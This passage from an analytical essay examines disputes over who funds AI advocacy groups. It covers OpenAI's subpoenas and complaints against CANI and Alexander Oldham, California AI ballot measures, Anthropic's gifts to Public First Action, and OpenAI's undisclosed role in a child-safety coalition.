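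OpenAI had not accused any nonprofit of wrongdoing in its counterclaims, and it had no public record of nonprofits campaigning jointly with Musk. Its one advantage over Chevron was that some of its requests covered only payments and contacts. The comparison with Chevron would be much less damaging if OpenAI had made only those requests.

### The case for disclosure

The strict rules on subpoenas leave a real problem unsolved. A court or legislature that hears from an apparently independent group has an interest in knowing whether one side is paying for the testimony. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer, defended the company's questions on similar grounds. "This is about transparency in terms of who funded these organizations," she told the San Francisco Standard, according to Futurism. Futurism also reports that the company's interest extended to investors in Anthropic, such as the Facebook co-founder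 Dustin Moskovitz.

Readers of a group's work may well want to know about such investors. But Anthropic was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, and a subpoena is for obtaining evidence in a particular case. O'Leary's argument is a better case for a general disclosure rule, which would apply equally to OpenAI's critics and supporters.

The federal courts have been working on disclosure rules for amicus briefs. Their existing rule for appeals, Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, requires a group to say whether a party or its lawyers wrote any of the brief or paid for it. The group must also name anyone else who gave money specifically for the brief, except its own members and lawyers. The exception for members is a loophole, because a person who wants to fund a brief anonymously can join the group first.

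A proposed amendment would have closed that loophole by treating anyone who gave more than $100 for the brief as an outsider if they had been a member for less than a year. It would also have required groups less than a year old to disclose when they were created. The public was divided, and the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) acknowledged "considerable opposition". The amendment was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the courts withdrew it in March, according to NTUF's *U.S. Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* (2026).

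In April 2026 the committee voted 5–1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement to name new members. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) cites *NAACP v. Alabama* and *First Choice* on the danger of scaring off members, and adds that the extent of the problem was unclear. The committee kept the requirement that new groups give their creation date and asked for final approval of the revised package that June. On the usual timetable for federal rules, the package could not take effect before December 2027.

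Neither version would have answered Kwon's question about Encode, because both cover only money given for a particular brief. A rival could pay most of a group's general budget without being disclosed. The rule also applies only to appeals, and Encode filed its brief in a trial court. A draft the committee published in 2024 would have required a group to disclose whether a party to the case had supplied a quarter or more of its revenue. A similar rule in the trial court would have required Encode to say whether Musk or xAI was one of its main funders, without naming any other donor. The committee dropped the idea after the public comments. It would not have covered funding from Meta or Anthropic's investors, since none of them was a party to Musk's lawsuit.

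## Two California ballot campaigns and OpenAI's complaints to the regulator

Encode's founder and at least some of its funders were publicly known. Less information was available about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political background who proposed two state laws on AI. OpenAI asked the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), California's regulator of campaign finance and lobbying, to investigate both CANI and Oldham.

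OpenAI had fair reasons to ask who CANI and Oldham were, but it did not show that a competitor was behind either. The commission dismissed the complaint about CANI in autumn 2025 for lack of evidence, and it does not seem to have announced a decision on the complaint about Oldham. CANI seems never to have named its main donors.

### CANI and AB 501

CANI became known in early 2025 as the sponsor of AB 501, a bill by Diane Papan, a Democrat in the California Assembly. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" that had taken in at least $100 million over any five-year period. It would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total or converting into a business or public benefit corporation. The bill did not name OpenAI, but few other charities are likely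 to have met its criteria.

Papan filed this version on 24 March. Ten days later she replaced all of it with provisions about liens on aircraft, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). Papan said she needed more time to work on the bill. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus repeated a rumour that Sam Altman had called her just before the change, but he offered no evidence. The language about nonprofits did not return. The governor signed AB 501 on 27 September 2026 as a law on lawsuits and liens, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 501* (2026).

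The original bill was already dead when Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reported, on 1 May, that OpenAI had written to CANI. Ann O'Leary, the company's lawyer and Governor Newsom's former chief of staff, asked to meet CANI's president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, and to know the group's sources of funding. She said she was asking because several of its positions "echo themes and language" from Musk's campaign against OpenAI, and she wanted to know about any "affiliation or coordination".

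CANI was so new that it had not yet filed a tax return. Its registered agent was a lawyer at a prominent political law firm. Tech Report (2025) described its founders as nonprofits, researchers and consumer advocates, without naming any. A company may reasonably ask who funds such a group when the group sponsors a bill aimed almost entirely at that company. A letter was also a mild way to ask, because CANI could refuse to answer without hiring anyone to object.

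The "echo" was a much weaker reason, because opponents of the restructuring were likely to make the same points about charity law with or without Musk. AB 501's supporters could have found those points in many places. An online appeal for signatures, *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion*, quoted thezvi, who had called the change possibly the greatest theft in human history. In its letter to California's attorney general two weeks later, OpenAI itself approvingly quoted the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit, which had praised the capped-profit structure as a "fundamental safeguard". Nobody would conclude from this that OpenAI was coordinating with Musk.

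### The denial and the donors

CANI spokesperson Becky Warren told Politico that "the coalition is not funded by Elon Musk" and called it a grassroots organisation. She said its funders included Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had supported legal protection for AI whistleblowers, and the family of Suchir Balaji.

Balaji was a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in November 2024. The police found that he had killed himself, but his parents believe he was murdered. They had asked Musk, who had publicly questioned the finding, to look into the death further. This is the nearest thing to a connection between Musk and a known funder of CANI. It is weak, because the family's quarrel with OpenAI came from their son's work there and his death, which would have given them reason to support the bill even if Musk had never sued OpenAI.

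Warren also pointed to well-known scientists who supported CANI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. LeCun worked for Meta, an OpenAI competitor that had itself asked the state to stop the restructuring. But he had signed a public petition for AB 501, as Marcus mentions, and his employer was publicly known, so a competitor trying to hide its involvement would have been unlikely to start with him.

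The larger problem is that Warren's answer covered little. She denied that Musk funded the group and said it was "not a Musk group". The OpenAI Files, published the following month, included a statement of independence that went much further. Warren's list of donors was also incomplete. She said only that they "included" Lessig and the Balaji family, and did not say how much they gave. CANI could pay a spokesperson and sponsor legislation, and it is unclear whether a professor and a bereaved family covered all of those expenses.

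### The complaint about CANI

OpenAI next tried to subpoena CANI, apparently before it subpoenaed Encode or the Midas Project. In July 2025 it complained to the FPPC about CANI. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), which credits Politico, quotes O'Leary accusing the group of "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", the state's main law on lobbying and campaign money. OpenAI alleged that CANI had lobbied without reporting it and that its president was a sham.

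Gardner lived in New York and taught test preparation for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, OpenAI called him a "prop" meant to "hide the true identity" of one of its opponents. He seems an unlikely leader for a campaign in Sacramento. His background and the unnamed donors make it somewhat more plausible that someone else was making the decisions, though many small groups have obscure presidents. Neither fact indicates who that might have been.

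OpenAI relied on Gardner's address for a link to Musk. Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and Musk runs Tesla. The owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street, which "used to be called Tesla Street". "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they told the San Francisco Standard, as The Decoder reports. The clue was weak even without their explanation, since someone hiding his part in a campaign would have good reason not to house its president under the name of his own car company.

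The lobbying allegation was more serious, because California requires organisations that pay to influence legislation to report what they spend, whether they are real grassroots groups or fronts. But the two allegations needed different proof. If CANI had failed to report its work for AB 501, the FPPC could have fined it without learning anything about Musk, and a donation from Musk would not have been illegal in itself.

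The commission dismissed the complaint that autumn for lack of evidence. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *2025 Annual Report* explains that its enforcement staff investigate a complaint "if there is sufficient information to believe" that somebody broke the law. OpenAI's complaint evidently did not meet that standard, even though the company had a well-connected lawyer and months to prepare. The dismissal counts against the accusation that CANI lobbied illegally. It reveals much less about the donors, because a regulator that finds too little evidence of a violation does not need to find out who funded the group.

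### Ramarao's ballot measure

With AB 501 gone, CANI turned to the voters. Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot if enough voters sign a petition. On 1 December 2025, Poornima Ramarao, Balaji's mother, filed a measure. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* names CANI as its sponsor.

The first version of Ramarao's initiative would have created a state board to oversee research charities with assets above $1 billion. The board would have had the power to reverse any conversion to a for-profit organisation since the start of 2024, probably including the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. Ramarao amended the text on 5 January 2026, under the title *California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (2026), and the official descriptions of the amended version no longer mention this power.

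The remaining provisions would still have required companies covered by the measure to get the board's approval before materially expanding the capabilities of advanced AI, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), a review by the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, describes fines of up to $20 million for evading the rules. A company that broke its conversion agreement with the state could have owed a penalty at least equal to the market value of all its assets. If the authorities took no action, members of the public could have sued and kept between a quarter and half of the money. Provisions this severe gave OpenAI good reason to want to know who was behind the proposal.

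Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that CANI's website carried an open letter asking for money from "Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin, Jeff Bezos" and other rich people who might help. CANI was therefore willing to take money from the two men OpenAI most suspected, which makes O'Leary's original question look more reasonable. But the letter also makes it less likely that Musk was already funding the group, since it would then have had no need to ask him. The letter could have been a disguise, but it would have drawn attention to the connection CANI was supposed to be hiding.

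Ramarao needed the money because she had to collect 546,651 valid signatures. Ballotpedia puts the average cost of a California ballot campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or about $15 for each required signature. The state cleared her to begin on 4 February 2026 and recommended handing in signatures for the November ballot by 17 April if officials were to check them by random sample. To meet that date, the campaign would have had to gather about 7,600 valid signatures a day. The petition could run until 3 August, but signatures that officials verified after late June could only have counted toward a later election.

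There seems to be no record that the campaign submitted enough signatures, and the measure doesn't appear to have reached the November ballot. If the campaign failed for lack of money, that is fairly good evidence that Musk wasn't funding it. The average campaign costs less than a ten-thousandth of what he and his partners had offered for OpenAI's assets. The petition was also circulating while his lawsuit went to trial, when he cared a great deal about the subject. He could still have helped with AB 501 the year before and then lost interest in CANI.

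The main funders remain unknown, since neither the FPPC complaint nor the petition seems to have produced a public list of large donors. Somebody covered CANI's expenses in 2025, and Ramarao's official contacts for the measure were lawyers at Rutan & Tucker, a commercial firm. The lawyers may have charged little, or Lessig and the Balaji family may have given more than outsiders would guess.

### Alexander Oldham's two measures

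Oldham filed two measures on the same day that Ramarao filed hers. He was born and raised in the East Bay, had worked for years in his family's small boat-charter business and had once hoped to make films. The account of him in SFist, a local news site, relies largely on an interview he gave to Politico. He said he had written the measures himself, using chatbots for help on legal points, without lawyers or consultants.

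One measure would have created a commission with the power to license AI companies, audit them and refuse them permission to expand what their systems could do. Companies would also have needed a plan to share the benefits of AI with the public and with workers who lost their jobs to it. The other measure covered only large AI developers that were nonprofits or had a declared public benefit. They would have had to convince a second commission that they were keeping their promises to serve humanity.

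According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), the commission in the narrower measure could have fined a company 5 percent of its annual revenue for a first violation, rising to 100 percent if the company failed to correct the problem. Executives could have faced fines of up to $10 million per violation, and some kinds of wilful misconduct would have carried up to five years in prison.

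After the state cleared both measures for signature gathering in February 2026, people in the field contacted Oldham to ask who he was. OpenAI looked into his background and found two connections, which it reported to the FPPC that month. His stepsister had a senior job at Anthropic, and his mother had once invested with a friend, Guy Ravine, a technology entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI also raised a possible link to CANI, because the measures had arrived on the same day.

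These leads involved Anthropic, a competitor; Ravine, a defeated opponent with a grudge; and CANI, a group that OpenAI had already failed to connect to Musk. The three had no obvious reason to work together, and evidence for one lead did little to support the others.

One problem with the Anthropic theory is that Anthropic is itself a public benefit corporation based in San Francisco, so the narrower measure would very probably have covered it. The company would then have paid between 1 and 2 percent of its Californian revenue each year to support a commission that could also fine it everything it earned. The broader measure was aimed at all large AI developers. A competitor might back a law that hurt everyone if it expected to suffer least, but nothing in the descriptions of these measures suggests that Anthropic would have escaped lightly. If Anthropic never expected the measures to pass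 and only wanted to annoy OpenAI, risking its reputation on two proposals with no money behind them would have been a strange way to do it.

Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had nothing to do with them. It objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees". Oldham said he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier. "I didn't even think of her," he told Politico. He had met Ravine a few times about ten years before. Ravine also denied any involvement.

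OpenAI's suspicion about CANI deserves a closer look than either family connection does, because Ramarao's and Oldham's measures have consecutive file numbers and share an unusual idea. The first version of Ramarao's measure reserved three seats on its board for people who had written proposals about how a company could best fulfil its mission, or for their representatives. Oldham's narrower measure would have created an annual public competition for proposals on much the same subject. Anyone who compared the texts might well have asked whether their authors had talked.

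There are innocent explanations for the overlap. All the measures needed to start around then to have a chance at the November 2026 ballot, and OpenAI filed one four days later. Consecutive numbers are likely when only a few people file on the same day. CANI had been campaigning in public for most of a year, so Oldham or his chatbots could have picked up ideas from its supporters, though he said he had never heard of the group. The overlap would have justified asking him and Ramarao about it, but nobody seems to have produced a message, a payment or a shared draft.

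SFist reports that many advocates were sceptical of Oldham's proposals and dismissed them, and that some safety advocates declined to assess them because they did not know who he was. These people might have been expected to welcome stricter rules for AI companies, so their caution makes OpenAI's curiosity about him hard to dismiss as paranoid. They could deal with their doubts by staying away from him, however, whereas OpenAI asked a state agency to investigate him.

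Within days of the complaint, Oldham withdrew both measures. On 26 February, the state's initiative coordinator, Joan Hackeling, notified county officials that Oldham had withdrawn the narrower one (Hackeling 2026, *Initiative*), and she sent a second notice the same day about the other. Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". He also told Politico that he had never meant to run a serious campaign and had only wanted to draw attention to the lack of accountability in AI.

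Oldham's withdrawal is poor evidence that he was running a front. A real front might give up when exposed, but so might an amateur who learned that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had asked the state to investigate his family's connections. Oldham also had little to lose by stopping, because he needed as many signatures for each measure as Ramarao did and had no organisation to collect them.

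The FPPC is concerned with hidden gifts to ballot campaigns because voters are supposed to know who is paying to persuade them. By the end of February there was no campaign, so the commission had little to examine. It may have closed the matter privately or may still have it open. The relationships that became public were with Oldham's stepsister, to whom he says he has not been close for 20 years, and a friend of his mother's. Oldham confirmed both, and neither involved any known payment for the measures.

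### The argument from anonymous donors

OpenAI's best argument is that outsiders cannot rule out a competitor among a group's donors if the group keeps their names private. This argument doesn't depend on the details about Tesla Place or the stepsister. A denial that mentions one billionaire doesn't rule out others, and even an honest spokesperson may not know if a competitor gave through a friend or a foundation. O'Leary called the question of who was really funding the critics "the more-than-million-dollar question".

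This accurately describes what outsiders knew about CANI. From Warren's answer, they could not rule out that its backer was a large shareholder in Anthropic, Meta, or even an intermediary for Musk. The backer's identity mattered because CANI was sponsoring a law that could have stopped the restructuring, and legislators voting on it would want to know if another AI company had paid for it. CANI probably had the weakest claim to be left alone of the groups OpenAI pursued.

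According to Gizmodo, a representative of OpenAI told nonprofits on a call that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves". Secrecy about donors leaves this possible but is weak evidence for it, because independent groups also keep their donors private. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of groups secretly backed by a competitor hide their donors and 60 percent of independent groups do too. If a group had a 5 percent chance of having such backing before anyone asked about its donors, learning that it hides them raises the chance to only about 7 percent. Secrecy would be much stronger evidence if independent groups nearly always published their donor lists.

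There are often good reasons not to name donors. A donor to CANI might work in the AI industry or hope to. The Balaji family had already said publicly that they believed someone had killed their son, and others who shared their suspicions may have been afraid of being named, whether or not that fear was reasonable. OpenAI's conduct made such donors more cautious, because anyone who watched it pursue Gardner over the name on his house could expect similar attention.

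CANI could have asked an outside accountant to compare its donor list with OpenAI's competitors, their executives and their largest known shareholders. It could then have published how much money, if any, had come from them, without naming donors. This check could have missed money given through an intermediary, but it would have been far more useful than a statement about Musk alone. OpenAI could have proposed it instead of demanding the donors' names, though neither side seems to have suggested it.

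Even a full disclosure rule would not have settled whether Oldham had backers. He said he wrote the measures alone, and no donor to them has come to light. If he had no backers, he had no donor list to publish, and no document could have proved to OpenAI that nobody was behind him.

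## Advocacy groups that AI companies did pay for

In two other cases, public records and announcements show that AI companies funded advocacy groups. Anthropic gave $40 million in two gifts in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic announced both gifts, so Public First Action was not its front group, although the nonprofit keeps most of its other donors private. OpenAI put $10 million into a child safety coalition in California, which came much closer to being a front because it recruited members without plainly telling them that OpenAI was paying.

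### Anthropic's gifts

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation raised money for the November 2026 congressional elections. The super PAC Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders together gave $50 million.

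On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which Republican and Democratic strategists had recently founded. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups on the other side. It listed aims it shared with Public First Action, including transparency rules for the most powerful models and export controls on AI chips. Both also opposed any federal law that would override state AI laws without replacing them with stronger safeguards.

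Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, the AI policy news site Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for election advertising. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a kind of American nonprofit that can lobby freely, can do some election work and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic revealed the restriction about two months after the gift, when Transformer asked whether the gift had broken a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer argued that the misunderstanding probably helped the group, which looked like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend the money.

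The group could still use Anthropic's money for advertisements about issues. In one campaign, it told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him in support of AI safeguards. Such an advertisement doesn't necessarily count as election spending, because it contains no instruction on how to vote. Nobody seems to have traced Anthropic's money to particular advertisements.

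The restriction may also have had less effect than it appears to. Tax rules forbid a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it could then spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic could therefore have enlarged the group's election budget without paying for any of it.

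The largest known fight was over a Manhattan seat in Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including Public First Action's, spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent $8 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take his cues from "the two big AI companies". Technically, neither company had paid for the campaign, because Anthropic's gift could not be used on the race and Brockman had given his own money.

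Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. This time Anthropic (2026) stated immediately that the group could not use either gift to influence a federal, state or local election. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had no such restriction on his own money. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that he gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. On 21 October, Rozen gave the company's total as "at least $40 million", and the press does not seem to have reported another gift between then and the election.

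Most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Bores had also lost, though the AI money supporting him was more than twice what Leading the Future had spent on the race.

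### The "dark money" charge

Leading the Future accuses its opponents of being a "dark money" network that serves one company. The charge is largely correct about dark money, which is political spending by groups that don't name their donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to three allied super PACs by April 2026. None of that money could have been Anthropic's, so it came from donors whose names aren't public. A super PAC normally has to identify its donors, but when a nonprofit passes the money along, only the nonprofit's name appears.

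Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in Washington, but that is an awkward defence for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue.

The claim that the network serves one company has less support. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Even if nobody else gave more before Anthropic's second gift, the company's share would have been at most 40 percent. Brad Carson, who leads the group, has said that employees of OpenAI and Google also gave, but outsiders can't tell how much of the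 rest came from Anthropic's staff and shareholders. Two of the six people who had given directly to the super PACs by April worked at Anthropic. One of them was Jan Leike, who used to work at OpenAI.

Leading the Future is more open about its donors, since it names everyone who gives to the super PAC itself, but less open about where the money goes. Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had complained to the Federal Election Commission that two Leading the Future affiliates hid the recipients of more than 90 percent of their spending behind new Delaware companies. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, keeps its donors private. After the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several anonymous accounts on X, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind them.

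Leading the Future could also be accused of serving one company. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the super PAC and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April. More than half of that was the $75 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that it does not direct the super PAC.

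Transformer questioned that reply in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had advised on setting up the super PAC, although he says he is no longer involved. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future answered that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders make all the decisions. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI", but nobody inside the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed has made a comparable statement about Musk.

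### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, four days after Calvin published his thread about OpenAI's subpoena, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a broader accusation on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch's report for Bloomberg, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", 404 Media reported. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

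Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also stressed how much the two sides had in common. In these replies, neither discussed whether the rules would help Anthropic. The company addressed that question when it announced its first gift, arguing that effective rules would bring it more scrutiny and should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

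Sacks's theory is partly plausible. A large company can pay for lawyers and safety staff more easily than a small one, and Anthropic would spend little to comply with a rule if it already did what the rule required. But SB 53 covers only the largest developers, so its requirements apply to Anthropic and competitors of similar size, but to few startups.

Anthropic's later proposals are also hard to explain as an attempt to burden only its competitors. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks. When Anthropic announced its second gift in July, it still asked for governments to be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It may have expected to meet such a standard more easily than other developers would, but government intervention had just harmed it too.

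Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post, according to Fortune (2026). His accusation mainly concerns what Anthropic argues for under its own name. Even if he were right about the company's motives, that would not show that any safety group was working for it.

### Funders who own part of Anthropic

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a paper by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as "front groups" for a network of rich donors around Anthropic. The figure in the title is a poor measure of what safety groups receive. About $37.8 billion of it is money that donors have promised but not yet given. The rest includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which also pays for global health and animal welfare. Another of the donors,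 Reid Hoffman, was an early backer of OpenAI and later sat on its board.

A more careful version of the argument is that some funders of safety groups also own part of Anthropic, so they may profit when those groups damage OpenAI. These funders include Jaan Tallinn and Omidyar Network, which helped fund the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, as was Sam Bankman-Fried through FTX, the exchange that later sold Anthropic shares to Omidyar.

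The interest that OpenAI alleged is real, but the dates make it unlikely that it produced the funders' concern about AI. Anthropic was founded in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, was already paying for AI safety research in 2015, so he had supported such work for about six years before he invested. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions*. In 2017 it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant.

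Founding dates are less helpful for some of the groups. Encode is slightly older than Anthropic but took up catastrophic risk later, so its age shows only that Anthropic did not create it. The Center for AI Safety and the Midas Project are younger than Anthropic, so their dates can't show whether Anthropic's investors shaped their views.

The overlap probably exists because people who already believed that advanced AI was dangerous gave money to safety groups, and some of them also invested in a company whose founders had left OpenAI promising to be more careful. These donors can be sincere about safety and also want their investment to gain value.

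Some of the groups have also acted against Anthropic's interests. The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would have applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors. Similarly, Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which is backed by OpenAI investor Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill that OpenAI had endorsed.

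This argument about shareholders may become stronger, because Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If much of that goes to safety groups, many more of them will depend on money directly from Anthropic's success.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's coalition grew out of a dispute with Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media and technology. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored to restrict children's access to chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI responded with a competing one.

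OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Under both texts, the measure with more votes would win, so OpenAI's weaker measure could have cancelled the stronger one by getting more votes. On 9 January 2026 the two sides instead announced a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote it, said the act would require age checks and parental controls, and would ban advertising aimed at children and manipulating them through emotional dependence.

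Other child safety groups thought OpenAI had got too much in return. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked the company to withdraw the measure because it offered narrow protections and limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, so limits on lawsuits mattered a great deal to the company, whatever it thought about child safety.

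On 8 January, the day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers formed a committee to promote the measure, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation summarised in Zukas (2026), *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*. The state regulator's list of large contributors, FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, shows $10 million from OpenAI as the only contribution for the measure. Common Sense Media, which wrote the measure's text, is not on the list.

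State records did identify OpenAI. Its *Statement of Members* (2026) shows that the committee's legal name included the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, who had accused OpenAI's critics of dodging questions about their funding, signed that filing on 22 January.

The coalition gave much less information to the groups it tried to recruit. In February its emails described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. After meetings with opponents that month, the partners put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse principles on AI and child safety, this time without naming OpenAI at all. The Standard called the principles "vague but fairly uncontroversial", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. A small nonprofit could easily have endorsed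 them without looking into who had sent them.

The coalition announced itself on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. When the Standard began calling members, one said it had not known of the company's involvement. Two others resigned after they found out. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Wilkins reported in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, had discovered the connection and declined to join. Most of the fourteen seem to have stayed, so some may have known about OpenAI's involvement or not minded it.

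OpenAI has not publicly explained in detail why the emails and website left out its name. Lehane told KQED that working with Common Sense Media greatly appealed to the company, which explains the joint measure but not the recruitment. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions before publication. In its defence, the company had announced its support for the measure, and anyone who looked up the committee would have found the sponsor. But the emails named a different and more trusted sponsor, so recipients had no obvious reason to look up the committee.

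### How the two cases compare

Anthropic announced each gift publicly, but its first announcement left out a restriction that made the gift less politically powerful than people thought. OpenAI complied with the filing rules but left its name out of messages to people whose support it wanted. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", meaning a company's imitation of a grassroots campaign. "Front group" fits less well because OpenAI's sponsorship was in the public record, but the coalition did present itself to possible members as more independent than it was.

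The groups differ more in who controls them. OpenAI's lawyers created the coalition's committee, and OpenAI supplied all of its known money. Common Sense Media had some influence as the measure's author, but the other members do not seem to have had any formal power over the campaign. Public First Action has its own leaders and had raised most of its money from sources other than Anthropic. Anthropic set a condition on its gifts, and the group has a reason to keep Anthropic happy if it hopes for a third $20 million gift. However, no public evidence shows that Anthropic chose the group's candidates or approved its advertisements.

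Neither group is known to have campaigned for anything its funder opposed. Public First Action's priorities match the list in Anthropic's first announcement almost exactly, so its positions are poor evidence of independence, even though some would impose duties on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted a stricter ballot measure than it had first proposed, then shelved the measure, but it made those concessions because of bargaining with Common Sense Media and opposition from outside groups. Coalition members who objected to OpenAI's role resigned, and there is no sign that they changed its position before they left.

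## How much a rival's backing should count against an accusation

Nobody has shown that Musk or any other competitor secretly ran one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. Even if somebody had, people would still have had to decide whether the group's accusations against OpenAI were true. How much the hidden backing should affect their answer depends largely on whether they could check the accusations themselves.

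### Claims that readers can check

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. When the reply attacks the person who made the claim, philosophers usually call it an ad hominem argument. For example, readers of The OpenAI Files could check its account of OpenAI's old exit agreement against press reports, and the agreement's terms would have been the same even if Musk had paid for the site.

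A legal argument requires even less trust in whoever makes it. Encode told the court that the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public, and the judge could check that claim against Delaware law. Legislators could judge AB 501 by its text, even though CANI kept most of its donors anonymous.

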